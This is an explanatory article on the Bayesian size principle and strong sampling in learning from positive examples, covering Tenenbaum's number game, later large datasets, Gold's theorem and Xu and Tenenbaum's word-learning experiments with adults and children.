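# The size principle and strong sampling in Bayesian generalization from examples

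## Generalizing from a few positive examples

The size principle is a rule from the Bayesian study of concept learning, which treats learning from examples as a problem in probability. It concerns a learner who sees only positive examples, meaning things that belong to the concept. If the examples were drawn from the concept itself, an assumption called strong sampling, then smaller candidate concepts that contain all the examples deserve more belief than larger ones, and their advantage grows exponentially with the number of examples. Psychologists have argued for more than two decades over whether people assume strong sampling and when they would be right to.

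In *Generalization, similarity, and Bayesian inference*, Tenenbaum and Griffiths (2001) illustrate the problem with the example of a doctor studying a hormone. The body produces the hormone naturally, and both too little and too much of it are probably harmful. Its level can be anywhere from 0 to 100 on an arbitrary scale. The doctor has examined one healthy patient, whose level was 60, and must decide which other levels to consider healthy.

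If a healthy patient has a level of 60, then 61 is surely healthy too and 95 probably is not, but this one example does not determine where the healthy range begins or ends. The range might be 58 to 63, 40 to 80, or 0 to 100, and the patient fits each equally well. More healthy patients could show that a range is too narrow, as a patient at 45 would for 58 to 63. They could never show that 0 to 100 is too wide, because a range that contains the whole true range also contains every example that could come from it. An unhealthy patient at 85 would show this, but a learner with only positive examples never sees one.

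### Hypotheses as sets

A Bayesian learner starts with a list of hypotheses. Each hypothesis h is the set of items that would belong to the concept if h were true. For example, "healthy levels run from 55 to 64" is the set of ten whole numbers from 55 to 64. The sets may overlap and need not be intervals, but only one of them is correct. If a teacher wrote 60, 30 and 50 on the board as examples of a mathematical concept, "multiples of ten" would be an obvious hypothesis, and 80 would be more likely than 47 to belong to the concept. If the same three numbers were healthy hormone levels, 47 would be more likely to belong than 80.

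Suppose the doctor uses whole numbers and considers only three nested ranges: a narrow one from 55 to 64 (10 levels), a medium one from 50 to 69 (20 levels) and a wide one from 40 to 79 (40 levels).

The prior, P(h), is the doctor's degree of belief in each range before seeing any patient. With nothing to go on, each gets 1/3. (A prior can also favour hypotheses with short descriptions, which is a different thing from favouring small sets.)

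The likelihood, P(x | h), is the probability of seeing the example x if h were the true range. A range that does not contain x gets a likelihood of zero. The likelihood of ranges that do contain x is disputed, and for now it can be set to 1 for each of them.

The posterior, P(h | x), is the doctor's belief in each range after seeing the patient. Bayes' rule gives the posterior by multiplying each range's prior by its likelihood, then dividing by the sum of these products so that the results add up to 1.

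P(h | x) = P(x | h) P(h) / Σ P(x | h′) P(h′), where the sum runs over every hypothesis h′ on the list.

For the patient at 60, each product is 1 × 1/3 and the total is 1, so the posterior for every range is 1/3, the same as the doctor's prior. If the patient's level had been 52, the product for the narrow range would have been zero. The other two products would still be 1/3 each, for a total of 2/3, so each of those ranges would have a posterior of 1/2.

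The doctor does not really need to know which range is correct. The practical question is whether the next patient, at 67 say, has a healthy level. Tenenbaum and Griffiths use the term hypothesis averaging for the step that answers it: add up the posterior probabilities of all the hypotheses that contain the new item. With C for the true concept and y for the new item,

P(y ∈ C | x) = Σ P(h | x), with the sum running over every h that contains y.

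All three ranges contain 62, so its probability of being healthy is 1. Only the medium and the wide range contain 67, which gives 2/3. Only the wide range contains 75, which gives 1/3. Every range on the list has a sharp edge, and yet the doctor's confidence declines by degrees. (The complete certainty about 62 comes from having only three ranges. With every possible interval on the list, only 60 itself would get a probability of 1.)

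### Shepard's consequential region

The psychologist Roger Shepard had worked out this kind of reasoning for the simplest case, in which a learner generalizes from one stimulus to another. In *Toward a Universal Law of Generalization for Psychological Science*, Shepard (1987) placed stimuli in a "psychological space" and showed that the probability of carrying a response over from one stimulus to another decays roughly exponentially with the distance between them. He proposed that the learner takes the first stimulus to lie in a consequential region, a part of the space where everything has the same consequence (every worm there is good to eat, for instance). The learner knows only that the region contains the first stimulus, not its location, size or shape, so nearby stimuli are more likely to lie inside it than distant ones. For example, of all the intervals of length 20 that contain 60,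 three quarters also contain 65, but only one quarter also contain 75. Averaging over intervals of every length gives a smooth curve. *Perceptual-cognitive universals as reflections of the world* (Shepard, 2001) explained that this curve depends very little on how probable the learner thinks each length is. Any reasonable choice gives something close to an exponential, and the choice that assumes least about size (the "maximum entropy" prior) gives an exact exponential.

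Shepard's evidence included colour judgements by people and colour responses by pigeons, and Marjieh, Jacoby and colleagues (2024) have since extended the claim to more lifelike material in *The Universal Law of Generalization Holds for Naturalistic Stimuli*. Pigeons presumably do not compute integrals to generalize this way, and they may not need to. In *Connectionist Implementation of a Theory of Generalization*, Shepard and Kannappan got the same exponential curve from a small simulated network with 20 input units. Its hidden units stood for regions of different sizes, and a simple rule strengthened connections after each success.

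### Weak and strong sampling

The analysis so far assigns a likelihood of 1 to each range that contains the example. Whether this is right depends on how the doctor found the patient.

Suppose that the doctor took the next person in the waiting room, whoever it happened to be, measured a level of 60, and only then examined the person and found good health. This is weak sampling: someone picks an item without regard to the concept and afterwards finds that it belongs. If all 101 levels from 0 to 100 are equally common in the waiting room, the chance of meeting a 60 is 1/101, whatever the healthy range may be. And given a level of 60, good health is certain under every hypothesis that contains 60. So each of those hypotheses has the same likelihood, 1/101. A constant that multiplies every term drops out of Bayes' rule, which is why the convention is to write

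P(x | h) = 1 if x is in h, and 0 otherwise.

Widening the healthy range gives no advantage here. It raises the probability that the next person is healthy, which is |h|/101, where |h| is the size of the range. But it lowers the probability that a healthy person has a level of exactly 60, which is 1/|h|. The product is again 1/101.

Now suppose instead that the doctor opened a cabinet that holds only the files of patients already in certified good health, and pulled one out at random. This is strong sampling: the example comes from the concept itself, in the simplest case with every member equally likely to turn up. If the healthy range is 55 to 64, the chance of pulling out a 60 is 1 in 10. If it is 40 to 79, the chance is 1 in 40. In general,

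P(x | h) = 1/|h| if x is in h, and 0 otherwise.

Where items vary continuously, |h| is a length or a volume, and the likelihood is a probability density.

With even priors, the products for the three ranges are now 1/30, 1/60 and 1/120. They add up to 7/120, and dividing each by that total gives the posteriors in the last column.

| Healthy range | Size | Posterior under weak sampling | Posterior under strong sampling |
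|---|---|---|---|
| 55 to 64 | 10 | 1/3 | 4/7 |
| 50 to 69 | 20 | 1/3 | 2/7 |
| 40 to 79 | 40 | 1/3 | 1/7 |

Averaging over the hypotheses as before gives a 67% probability that 67 is healthy under weak sampling and 43% under strong sampling. For 75, the probability falls from 33% to 14%.

The two stories differ only in how the example reached the doctor. The choice between the two likelihoods is therefore a claim about the world, and a learner can get it wrong. Navarro, Dry and Lee (2012), in *Sampling Assumptions in Inductive Generalization*, illustrate this with seventeenth-century European ornithologists, who had seen a very large number of swans, all of them white. Their birds were a good sample of European swans but much weaker evidence that all swans are white, because swans differ systematically from place to place and the Australian ones are black.

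How much the assumption matters in a given case depends on which hypotheses are in play. Navarro and colleagues work through a learner who knows that Singapore and Cairns lie in the tropics and must guess about Brisbane. Of ten possible latitude bands in their illustration, five contain both cities, and four of those five also contain Brisbane. With even priors, weak sampling puts the probability that Brisbane is tropical at 80%. Strong sampling brings it down only to 75%, since the smallest of the five bands happens to be one that includes Brisbane. (Brisbane is in fact a few degrees outside the tropics, so neither learner does very well.)

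The sampling assumption matters more when the thing to be learned is complicated. Navarro and colleagues point to a long-running question about what anyone can learn from positive examples alone, which goes back to E. Mark Gold's 1967 theorem on language acquisition. Positive examples are not enough to learn some complex structures under weak sampling, but learners can learn much more from them under strong sampling. However, if only some people assume strong sampling, that assumption is a poor explanation for how everyone learns things such as a first language.

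### Why one example cannot settle the matter

It is hard to tell which sampling assumption a person makes, because a difference in priors can cancel out a difference in likelihoods. Suppose a doctor assumes strong sampling but started out believing that healthy ranges tend to be wide, with priors of 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7 for the narrow, medium and wide ranges. Multiplying these by the likelihoods of 1/10, 1/20 and 1/40 gives 1/70 each time, so the posterior is 1/3 for every range. This doctor will give the same answers about 67 and 75 as a colleague who assumes weak sampling and started with equal priors. Shepard's exponential curve doesn't distinguish the two assumptions either. Tenenbaum and Griffiths note that generalization from one example has the same general shape under both.

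A second example does separate the two doctors. Suppose another healthy patient has a level of 62. The doctor who assumes weak sampling learns nothing, since all three ranges contain 62, and still gives 67 a probability of 2/3. The doctor who assumes strong sampling again multiplies the ranges' probabilities by 1/10, 1/20 and 1/40, normalizes to get posteriors of 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7, and now gives 67 a probability of 3/7. Testing the sampling assumption therefore requires experiments that vary the number of examples.

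### The competing views

Tenenbaum and Griffiths are the main proponents of strong sampling, and hold that under many conditions it is natural for a learner to treat positive examples as random draws from the concept. Weak sampling was Shepard's default for single stimuli and fits Evan Heit's Bayesian account of inductive reasoning. Under weak sampling, an example only eliminates the hypotheses that don't contain it. Navarro and colleagues argue for mixed sampling, in which the learner takes each example to be strongly sampled with some probability and weakly sampled otherwise. Patrick Shafto, Noah Goodman and Thomas Griffiths have developed the theory of helpful selection, in which someone who knows the concept picks examples that make it easy to infer. Other accounts, such as Robert Nosofsky's exemplar models, rely on memory and comparison instead of inference over sets. In exemplar models,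 the learner stores the examples and judges a new item by its similarity to them.

In *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning*, Tenenbaum argued that judging by similarity to stored examples is itself a special case of Bayesian learning. Still, exemplar models and Bayesian models with strong sampling make different predictions. Suppose one healthy patient has a level of 60 and a second has 62. Under strong sampling, the likelihood alone can make a level of 70 look less healthy after the second patient than before, even though 62 is closer to 70 than 60 is. Most exemplar models add together a separate curve around each stored example, so they cannot easily produce this result without an extra assumption, such as a scale of distance that shrinks as examples accumulate.

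## Strong sampling and the size principle in the number game

The doctor who assumed strong sampling multiplied each range's probability by 1/|h| for the first patient and by 1/|h| again for the second. If every example is a separate random draw from the concept, each later one brings the same factor. For a set X of n examples, then,

P(X | h) = (1/|h|)^n if h contains every example, and 0 otherwise.

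Now take two hypotheses that both contain all the examples, h1 and a larger one, h2. Dividing one likelihood by the other gives

P(X | h1) / P(X | h2) = (|h2| / |h1|)^n.

Under the size principle, if h2 is twice as large as h1, one example favours h1 by 2 to 1, three examples by 8 to 1 and ten examples by 1,024 to 1. Under weak sampling, the ratio stays at 1 to 1 regardless of the number of examples.

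The usual illustration uses a computer program that accepts some of the whole numbers from 1 to 100, including 16. "Powers of two" has six members (2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64) and "even numbers" has 50, so the example 16 favours powers of two by 50/6, or about 8.3 to 1. If the examples are 16, 8, 2 and 64, the ratio is (50/6)^4, or about 4,800 to 1. The likelihoods themselves are tiny, but only their ratio matters. Gureckis Lab's *Bayesian Number Game*, an interactive teaching page, gives the likelihoods as 0.00077 for powers of two and 0.00000016 for even numbers.

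The 4,800 has a plain meaning. Of the 50 even numbers, six are powers of two, which is 12%. Someone who drew four times at random from the even numbers would get nothing but powers of two about once in 4,800 attempts. If the concept really is "even numbers", the examples are a suspicious coincidence. If it is "powers of two", there is no coincidence to explain. (The formula allows the same number to turn up twice. If the program never repeated itself, the ratio would be about 15,000 to 1, so the simple version understates the case.)

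The probability of "powers of two" also depends on the prior. A learner who initially considered "even numbers" 100 times as likely would still favour "even numbers" by 12 to 1 after seeing 16, but would favour "powers of two" by 48 to 1 after all four examples. Each example multiplies the prior odds by the size ratio again, so enough examples will outweigh any fixed prior that does not rule out the smaller hypothesis entirely.

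The prior is also needed because the likelihood alone can favor hypotheses that are too narrow. The smallest set containing 16, 8, 2 and 64 is the set of exactly those four numbers, and its likelihood is about five times that of "powers of two". Only a low prior keeps this set, and odd rules such as "powers of two except 32", from having a higher posterior probability than "powers of two".

The tutorial *The Number Game & the Size Principle* considers seven candidate rules on the numbers 1 to 30, all equally likely at the start. After the single example 10, strong sampling gives "multiples of 10" a posterior probability of 62.5%, "numbers 1 to 10" 19%, "even numbers" 12.5% and "all numbers" 6%. After 10, 20 and 30, the probability of "multiples of 10" rises to 99%.

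### Ranges

The same reasoning applies to hormone levels, where the hypotheses are intervals. Let h0 be the shortest interval that contains all the examples and h1 a longer one that extends it by d in total, half at each end. The length of h1 is |h0| + d, so the ratio of its likelihood to that of h0 is

L = (|h0| / (|h0| + d))^n = 1 / (1 + d/|h0|)^n.

Tenenbaum and Griffiths use this ratio to account for two intuitions about healthy patients. A level of 70 seems more likely to be healthy if the patients' levels are 60, 50 and 30 than if they are 60, 58 and 59. It seems less likely to be healthy if there are eight patients with levels between 52 and 60 than if there are only two, with levels of 52 and 60.

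The highest level in each row below is 60, so an interval that extends h0 by 10 at each end (d = 20) just reaches 70. L compares only two intervals, but the doctor has to average over all possible intervals. The last column gives this average for a prior that treats all locations alike and has a density proportional to 1/length, a standard way to express ignorance about scale. If we ignore the ends of the scale, the average is 1/(1 + 10/|h0|)^(n−1).

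| Healthy levels seen | Examples | Length of h0 | L | Probability that 70 is healthy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60, 50, 30 | 3 | 30 | 0.22 | 56% |
| 60, 57, 52 | 3 | 8 | 0.023 | 20% |
| 60, 58, 59 | 3 | 2 | 0.00075 | 3% |
| 60, 52 | 2 | 8 | 0.082 | 44% |
| 60, 52, 57, 55 | 4 | 8 | 0.0067 | 9% |
| 60, 52, 57, 55, 58, 55, 53, 56 | 8 | 8 | 0.00004 | 0.3% |

The top half of the table shows the effect of spread, with the number of examples held at three. The bottom half shows tightening, in which generalization beyond a fixed range falls as more examples are added within it.

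With two hormones, the hypotheses become rectangles and size becomes area. The size principle then restricts generalization along the hormone whose levels vary little among the examples and allows broader generalization along the other. Tenenbaum and Griffiths report that people's judgements about two biochemical compounds fitted this pattern. Convergence on the smallest rectangle is slow, taking around 50 examples by Tenenbaum's estimate, because so many overlapping rectangles are nearly the same size.

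### The 1999 experiment

Tenenbaum tested the theory on eight people. He told them about short computer programs that return "yes" or "no" for each number up to 100, showed them one or more random numbers that a program accepted, and asked them to rate the probability that it would accept each of 30 test numbers.

Trials with a single example, such as 16 or 60, came first so that the other trials couldn't influence them. People rated most of the test numbers about equally, but rated those similar to the example slightly higher. Given 16, they rated 8 above 9 and 17 above 87. Given 60, they rated 50 above 51 and 63 above 43. People evidently treated numbers as similar if they shared arithmetic properties or were close in magnitude.

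Other trials gave four examples that fitted a simple rule, such as 16, 8, 2, 64 for "powers of two" or 60, 80, 10, 30 for "multiples of ten". Ratings were then close to 1 for numbers that fitted the rule and close to 0 for the rest, even though the examples also fitted broader rules. "Multiples of five" also covers the second set, and "even numbers" covers both.

In a third kind of trial, people saw four examples that were close together but fit no simple rule (16, 23, 19, 20 or 60, 52, 57, 55). They accepted numbers near the examples, and their ratings dropped below 0.5 about two or three steps above the highest example and below the lowest.

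People responded vaguely after seeing 16 alone, but after 16, 8, 2 and 64 they were nearly certain that the concept excluded even numbers that were not powers of two, as the size principle predicts. A learner who assumes weak sampling would favour "powers of two" over "even numbers" no more strongly after all four examples than after the first.

To test this quantitatively, Tenenbaum needed a list of hypotheses. Earlier studies of how similar people find the digits 0 to 9 had found that people group numbers by shared mathematical properties and by similar magnitude. He extended both kinds of grouping to the range 1 to 100. The 33 mathematical hypotheses were odd, even, square, cube and prime numbers, multiples and powers of small numbers, and numbers ending in the same digit. The magnitude hypotheses were all 5,050 intervals of consecutive numbers, which brought the total to 5,083.

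The prior gave a fraction λ of the probability to the mathematical hypotheses, split equally, and the remaining 1 − λ to the intervals. Each interval's share was proportional to (|h|/σ²)e^(−|h|/σ), an Erlang distribution that peaks at |h| = σ. Tenenbaum treated λ and σ as adjustable and reported results for λ = 1/2 and σ = 10. With these values, each mathematical hypothesis had a prior probability of 1/66, and the most probable intervals were about ten numbers long.

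The model's generalizations can be graded or all-or-none, depending on how far the smallest hypothesis that fits the examples leads the others. For 16, 8, 2 and 64, "powers of two" leads "even numbers" by 4,800 to 1 and so determines nearly all of the prediction. For 16, 23, 19 and 20, the interval 16 to 23 leads the interval 15 to 24 by only (10/8)^4, or about 2.4 to 1, so many intervals share the posterior and the averaged prediction falls off gradually outside the range of the examples. A single example leaves even more uncertainty. For 16 alone, with λ at 2/3, the Gureckis Lab demonstration gives "powers of four" the highest probability, 33%, because it has only three members, followed by "powers of two" at 16% and "squares" at 10%.

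Tenenbaum then removed parts of the model to see what each contributed. R² is the share of the variation in people's ratings that a model's predictions account for.

| Model | What it leaves out | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Full Bayesian model | nothing | 0.91 |
| SIM | the size term (each consistent hypothesis gets a likelihood of 1) | 0.74 |
| MIN | hypothesis averaging (it uses only the hypothesis with the highest likelihood) | 0.47 |

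SIM is the weak-sampling model, so the gap between 0.91 and 0.74 is the experiment's evidence for the size principle. SIM did well when people saw one example but did not narrow its generalizations when they saw four. MIN did well when four examples fitted a rule and generalized too little in all other cases. The comparison with MIN does not isolate the effect of averaging over hypotheses, because MIN picks the hypothesis with the highest likelihood and so leaves out the prior as well.

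An experiment with eight people can't support much more than this. The scores come from ratings averaged over the group, so they don't show whether all eight reasoned alike. The model had two adjustable parameters, and Tenenbaum chose both the hypotheses and the examples. He also told his subjects that the examples were random, so at best the experiment shows that people use the size of a hypothesis when they have been told that strong sampling holds. It doesn't test whether they assume strong sampling when nobody tells them.

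### Larger datasets

*A Large Dataset of Generalization Patterns in the Number Game* (Bigelow and Piantadosi, 2016) describes a far larger version of the experiment. It covers 255 sets of one to four examples, with yes-or-no answers for the numbers from 1 to 100. Their companion paper, *Inferring priors in compositional cognitive models*, reports about 250,000 ratings in total and uses them to estimate how readily people think of operations such as addition and multiplication. The answers again reflect both rules and numerical closeness, the same overall pattern as in 1999.

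The evidence for the size term has held up less well. In *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models*, Bazigaran and Sohn (2025) repeated Tenenbaum's comparison on this dataset, measuring the distance between predicted and actual answers on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1. At its default settings, the full model scored 0.36, slightly worse than the 0.33 it scored without the size term. Fitting the prior and an error rate to the data brought the full model to 0.30, but they did not report a fitted version without the size term, so the 0.30 and 0.33 are not directly comparable. Averaging over hypotheses mattered much more. A model that kept the prior but used only the single most probable hypothesis scored 0.60, and one that also dropped the prior scored 0.66.

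So on the largest dataset available, the size term adds little or nothing to the overall fit of the standard model. This is a problem for the 1999 result, though perhaps a smaller one than it appears, because many of the 255 sets contain a single example, where the size principle has least effect. Also, Tenenbaum's trials used examples with an obvious rule or range, whereas Bigelow and Piantadosi drew theirs from 79 concepts, including compositions such as 2^n + 1 that few people would recognize and that are not in the standard list of hypotheses.

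Lake, Jagadish and Jiang (2026), in *More accurate behavioral predictions with hybrid Bayesian-connectionist models*, examined more closely where the standard model goes wrong. They trained a neural network to imitate Tenenbaum's model, then adjusted it using people's answers to 178 of the sets. On 51 held-out sets, the network's predictions correlated with people's answers at 0.81, compared with 0.66 for the original model. The original model's R² was therefore about 0.44 on these sets, compared with 0.91 on the data from Tenenbaum's eight subjects.

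Two of the unseen sets show where the original model differs from people. Given 66 and 78, the model assigns a probability of 53% to "multiples of 6" and 5% to "even numbers". The ratio comes almost entirely from size, since there are 16 multiples of 6 and 50 even numbers, and (50/16)² is about 10. People mostly overlook the multiples of 6 and lean towards even numbers. Given 8, 80 and 48, the model assigns 89% to "multiples of 8", while people also accept even numbers, numbers ending in 8 and numbers in the eighties.

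One explanation is that people do favour small sets but don't readily think of "multiples of 6", which would mean the model's prior is wrong. Lake and colleagues' refits give this only weak support. When they let each of the 5,084 hypotheses in their version have its own prior, the correlation rose only from 0.66 to 0.67. When they also let each hypothesis have its own likelihood for every number, in place of 1/|h|, it rose to 0.78. Adding a setting to flatten or sharpen the whole posterior changed little. The second refit can't show which assumption failed, even though its larger gain appears to implicate the assumption that every member of a set is equally likely to turn up. That refit had more than half a million adjustable values, enough to reshape the hypotheses themselves.

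The dataset supports hypothesis averaging more clearly. *CogGym* (2026), a collection of human experiments for comparison with AI systems, highlights the set 15, 39, 35. All three numbers are odd, yet only 18% of the 11 people who saw them thought 41 was likely to come next. Every run of three recent language models produced the answer yes, with the explanation that 41 is odd. *CogGym* chose this case because the models disagreed with people, so it isn't typical. The size principle explains only part of people's caution. Three examples favour the range 15 to 39 over "odd numbers" by 8 to 1, but a range just two numbers longer would include 41.

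### Small features and similarity

The number game tests the size principle together with a particular list of hypotheses and a particular prior. In *Evidence for the size principle in semantic and perceptual domains*, Peterson and Griffiths (2017) tried to test the principle more directly, using similarity judgements.

Peterson and Griffiths started from a classic model in which the similarity of two things is the sum of the weights of the features they share. A zebra and a lion, for example, might share "has four legs" and "lives in Africa". Each feature picks out a set of objects, so it can serve as a hypothesis. If people's priors for the features are roughly equal, the size principle implies that a feature's weight should be proportional to 1 over the number of objects that have it. On a plot of log weight against log size, the points should fall on a line with a slope of −1. To test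 this without building a prior by hand, they took lists of which objects have which features, used regression to find the weights that best reproduced people's similarity ratings, and checked the slope.

The correlation between size and weight was negative in all 15 categories from a Belgian database, such as birds, tools and sports, and averaged −0.43. It was statistically significant in all but two, reptiles and mammals. In 17 older sets of word ratings, the correlation averaged −0.63, though one set of animals showed no relationship. In five sets of 120 photographs, with features taken from an image-recognition network, the correlations ranged from −0.32 to −0.48.

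The −0.63 is probably the weakest result, though it looks like the best. The regression gave most features a weight of zero, and Peterson and Griffiths excluded those, which often left only a handful in the older sets. The correlation of −1.00 for fish comes from only two features, and a line through two points always fits perfectly. The Belgian categories, with 43 to 97 usable features each, and the photographs, with more than 120, are better evidence.

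These results support a general tendency for narrower features to count for more, but not the exact 1/|h| law. The slopes differed widely from −1 and from one another, even between two nearly identical sets of fruit, and Peterson and Griffiths could not explain why.

It is also unclear whether the tendency has anything to do with sampling. Peterson and Griffiths explain that Navarro and Perfors showed in 2010 that the same relationship can arise without sampling. Suppose people look for coherent features, meaning features shared by objects that are all very similar to one another. Average similarity varies more among small groups than among large ones, just as averages of a few numbers vary more than averages of many. The groups with the highest averages will therefore tend to be small. Similarity judgements also don't involve a series of examples, so the method can't test the exponent n,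 the part of the size principle that most clearly separates strong sampling from weak.

### Learning from positive examples alone

Whatever these experiments show, strong sampling is theoretically attractive because it offers a way around Gold's 1967 theorem on language acquisition.

In Gold's analysis, a learner hears the sentences of a language one at a time, in any order, and every sentence eventually appears. After each sentence, the learner names a grammar. The learner succeeds if it eventually settles on a correct grammar and never changes it. Gold proved that no learner can succeed on every language in a class that contains all the finite languages and at least one infinite language.

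To see why, let the candidate concepts be "1 to k" for every k, plus "all whole numbers". An adversary who chooses the examples can show only 1 until the learner guesses "1 to 1", then repeat 1 and 2 until the learner guesses "1 to 2", and so on. If the learner gets stuck at some k and never guesses "1 to k", the adversary keeps repeating the numbers from 1 to k, and the learner fails to learn that concept. If the learner never gets stuck, the examples eventually include every whole number, but the learner keeps changing its guess and never settles on "all whole numbers".

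The trick depends on the adversary being able to hold examples back, which is impossible when examples are drawn at random from the concept. Missing examples can then substitute for negative ones. Suppose that one draw in ten from "all whole numbers" would be above 10. Then 50 draws in a row would all be 10 or below only about once in 200 attempts, so a learner who knows this and sees such a run can reasonably conclude that the concept stops at 10. If it doesn't, the learner will eventually see a larger number and can correct the mistake.

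In *Learning from Positive Data* (1996), the computer scientist Stephen Muggleton proved that a Bayesian learner given random positive examples can learn grammars and logic programs with an expected error as small as one likes. His upper bound on the error was only slightly worse than the bound for a learner who also sees negative examples. This is consistent with Gold's result because Gold required exact success and allowed examples in any order, while Muggleton's learner has to be right only with high probability, about most items, when examples are drawn at random.

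The benefit comes with a risk. A child who treats everything she hears as a random sample of the language will decide that any construction she never hears is ungrammatical. If a construction is grammatical but the adults around her avoid it, she'll be wrong, and hearing more of their speech will only make her more certain.

### What counts as size

The most basic objection to the size principle is that |h| depends on which items the learner counts, so it may not be a property of the hypothesis itself.

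If the numbers in the game ran to 1,000 instead of 100, "powers of two" would have nine members and "even numbers" would have 500. The same four examples, 16, 8, 2 and 64, would then favour powers of two by about 9.5 million to 1, rather than 4,800 to 1. Tenenbaum's instructions set the limit at 100. A child learning the word "dog" is given no such limit, and the size of the category might be the number of living dogs, of breeds, or of dogs the child has met.

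The assumed number of possible shapes can reverse a prediction. Tenenbaum and Griffiths asked people to compare patterns of three shapes, and suggested that size explains which shared features seem to matter. If there are m possible shapes, "all the same shape" covers m patterns, "triangle on top" covers m², and "all different shapes" covers m(m − 1)(m − 2). The first should count for most and the last for least. In an informal survey, nine out of ten people put "all the same" above "triangle on top", and eight out of another ten put "triangle on top" above "all different", as predicted. But the size principle predicts this order only if m is at least 4. With three possible shapes, "all different" covers six patterns and "triangle on top" covers nine, so "all different" should count for more.

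In a commentary on their article, the psychologist Dedre Gentner cites a related case in which people typically find AA more similar to BB than to AC. Size doesn't explain this, because with m possible letters there are m pairs of identical letters and also m pairs that begin with A.

Continuous scales raise the same difficulty. The interval from 1 to 100 is 11 times as long as the interval from 1 to 10, but on a logarithmic scale it is only twice as long. Four examples would favour the shorter interval by about 14,600 to 1 on the linear scale and by 16 to 1 on the logarithmic one. Biologists often measure concentrations on logarithmic scales, so either scale would be a plausible choice for the doctor.

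The size of a hypothesis, |h|, is a stand-in for probability. The likelihood is the chance of drawing the example from h, which equals 1/|h| only when all members of h are equally likely to be drawn. If m(x) is how often item x occurs in the population, and m(h) is the total for all items in h, then the likelihood of randomly drawing x from h is m(x)/m(h). When the learner compares h1 with h2 after n examples that fit both, the m(x) terms cancel and the likelihood ratio is (m(h2)/m(h1))^n. Muggleton measured the generality of a hypothesis this way, as the probability that a random item falls under it. With this measure, the ratio doesn't depend on the scale used to describe the items, and items that never occur don't add to a hypothesis's size.

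This removes the arbitrariness but requires the learner to know how common different items are. Tenenbaum and Griffiths acknowledge that strong sampling makes sense only with such a measure, while weak sampling works without one. The doctor with the cabinet of healthy patients' files would need to know how hormone levels are distributed in the whole population to judge how surprising it is that none of the files shows a level of 70.

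## Word-learning experiments and the dispute over their cause

Learning a word from examples is much like playing the number game, except that the learner isn't told how many things there are to choose from. Suppose an adult points at a Dalmatian and calls it a "fep". The word could mean Dalmatian, dog or animal, among many other things. Psychologists call these three levels subordinate, basic and superordinate. People normally name things at the basic level. Most people who see a Dalmatian, for example, say "dog".

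If the adult then points at two more Dalmatians and calls each a fep, "Dalmatian" seems a better guess than before. Yet the new examples rule out none of the three meanings, since every Dalmatian is also a dog and an animal. Counting which features occur with the word doesn't help either, because spots, dog features and animal features have all been present every time. The size principle does give a reason to narrow the guess, because three Dalmatians in a row would be a suspicious coincidence if "fep" meant dog.

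In *Word Learning as Bayesian Inference* (2007), Xu and Tenenbaum tested whether adults and young children follow the size principle when they learn words. Their experiments are the best-known evidence for it outside the number game, and psychologists have disputed the cause of the results ever since.

### One Dalmatian and three

The adults were 22 students at MIT and Stanford. They had to help Mr. Frog, a puppet who spoke a different language, find the objects he wanted. On each trial they saw photographs of one or three objects with a made-up name ("Here is a fep" or "Here are three feps"), then clicked on all the other objects they thought were feps in an array of 24.

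The array always held the same eight animals, eight vegetables and eight vehicles. Someone who had seen a Dalmatian would find two more Dalmatians in it, along with two other dogs (a Labrador and a basset hound) and four other animals (a cat, a bee, a seal and a bear). The vegetables and vehicles were divided the same way, with green peppers and yellow trucks in place of Dalmatians.

The first three trials showed a single object each: a Dalmatian, a green pepper and a yellow truck. Each of the other nine showed one of these objects with two more that matched it at one of the three levels. The Dalmatian appeared with two more Dalmatians, with a terrier and a mutt, or with a toucan and a pig.

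Xu and Tenenbaum ran two further experiments with 3- and 4-year-olds, 36 in each, using real toys that the children could handle. Each child saw either one example of every word or three. In the first experiment, the children picked toys freely from the array, and the results were noisy. They chose 31% of the basic-level matches (such as other dogs) after one example and 13% after three examples of the same narrow kind. Some children seemed unusually fond of the Dalmatians, which came from a line of toys based on a popular film, and some took little notice of the green peppers.

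In the second experiment, Xu and Tenenbaum replaced the Dalmatians with terriers and the green peppers with chili peppers. The experimenter also held up ten of the objects one by one and asked "Is this a fep?", so every child had to answer for each one. The table gives the results for the adults and these children. The row labels refer to dogs, but the percentages are averages over all three kinds of object.

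| Examples of the word | Adults: other dogs | Adults: other animals | Children: other dogs | Children: other animals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One Dalmatian | 76% | 9% | 40% | 17% |
| Three Dalmatians | 16% | 1% | 6% | 0% |
| Three kinds of dog | 91% | 4% | 75% | 8% |
| Three kinds of animal | 91% | 87% | 88% | 62% |

The first two rows show what researchers now call the suspicious-coincidence effect. Three Dalmatians are consistent with the same levels as one Dalmatian, but people extended the word to far fewer other kinds of dog after seeing three. Adults chose 96% of the other Dalmatians after one example and 95% after three, so they weren't simply choosing fewer items overall. When the three examples were different kinds of dog, both groups became more willing to include other dogs.

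The second experiment with children also tested whether they might just be counting how often a word goes with a certain kind of object, since three examples normally come with three namings. The experimenter named the single object three times, putting it down and picking it up again between namings, and named each of the three objects once. Children still generalized differently from one object than from three.

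The size principle accurately describes what people do in this task. The experiments provide little evidence about its exact form, though, because they only compare generalization from one example with generalization from three, and two points can't show whether a curve is exponential. Also, Mr. Frog knew the language and picked the examples rather than drawing them at random, so the procedure was closer to helpful selection.

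### Where the model gets its sizes

To apply the size principle quantitatively, Xu and Tenenbaum needed a size for "dog" and a size for "Dalmatian". They derived both from similarity ratings. After the word task, the same adults rated how similar pairs of the objects were on a scale from 1 to 9, making 403 ratings each. A standard clustering method then turned the average ratings into a tree. It joins the two most similar objects into a cluster, then keeps making the next closest join, between objects, clusters or one of each, until all the objects are in one cluster.

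Almost every cluster in the finished tree served as a hypothesis about what a word might mean. There were clusters for Dalmatians, dogs and animals, and also for mammals and for construction vehicles. The height of a cluster in the tree is the average dissimilarity of its members, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Height stands in for size, so the likelihood of n examples that all fall in a cluster is

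P(X | h) = (1 / (height of h + 0.05))^n.

The 0.05 stops the likelihood from becoming infinite for a cluster of height zero.

*Word learning as Bayesian inference* (Tenenbaum and Xu, 2000), an earlier report on adults, works through an example. The Dalmatian cluster has a height of 0.021, which gives it a likelihood of 14.08 for one example. The dog cluster has a height of 0.236 and a likelihood of 3.50. One Dalmatian therefore favours "Dalmatian" over "dog" by about 4 to 1, and three Dalmatians favour it by about 65 to 1.

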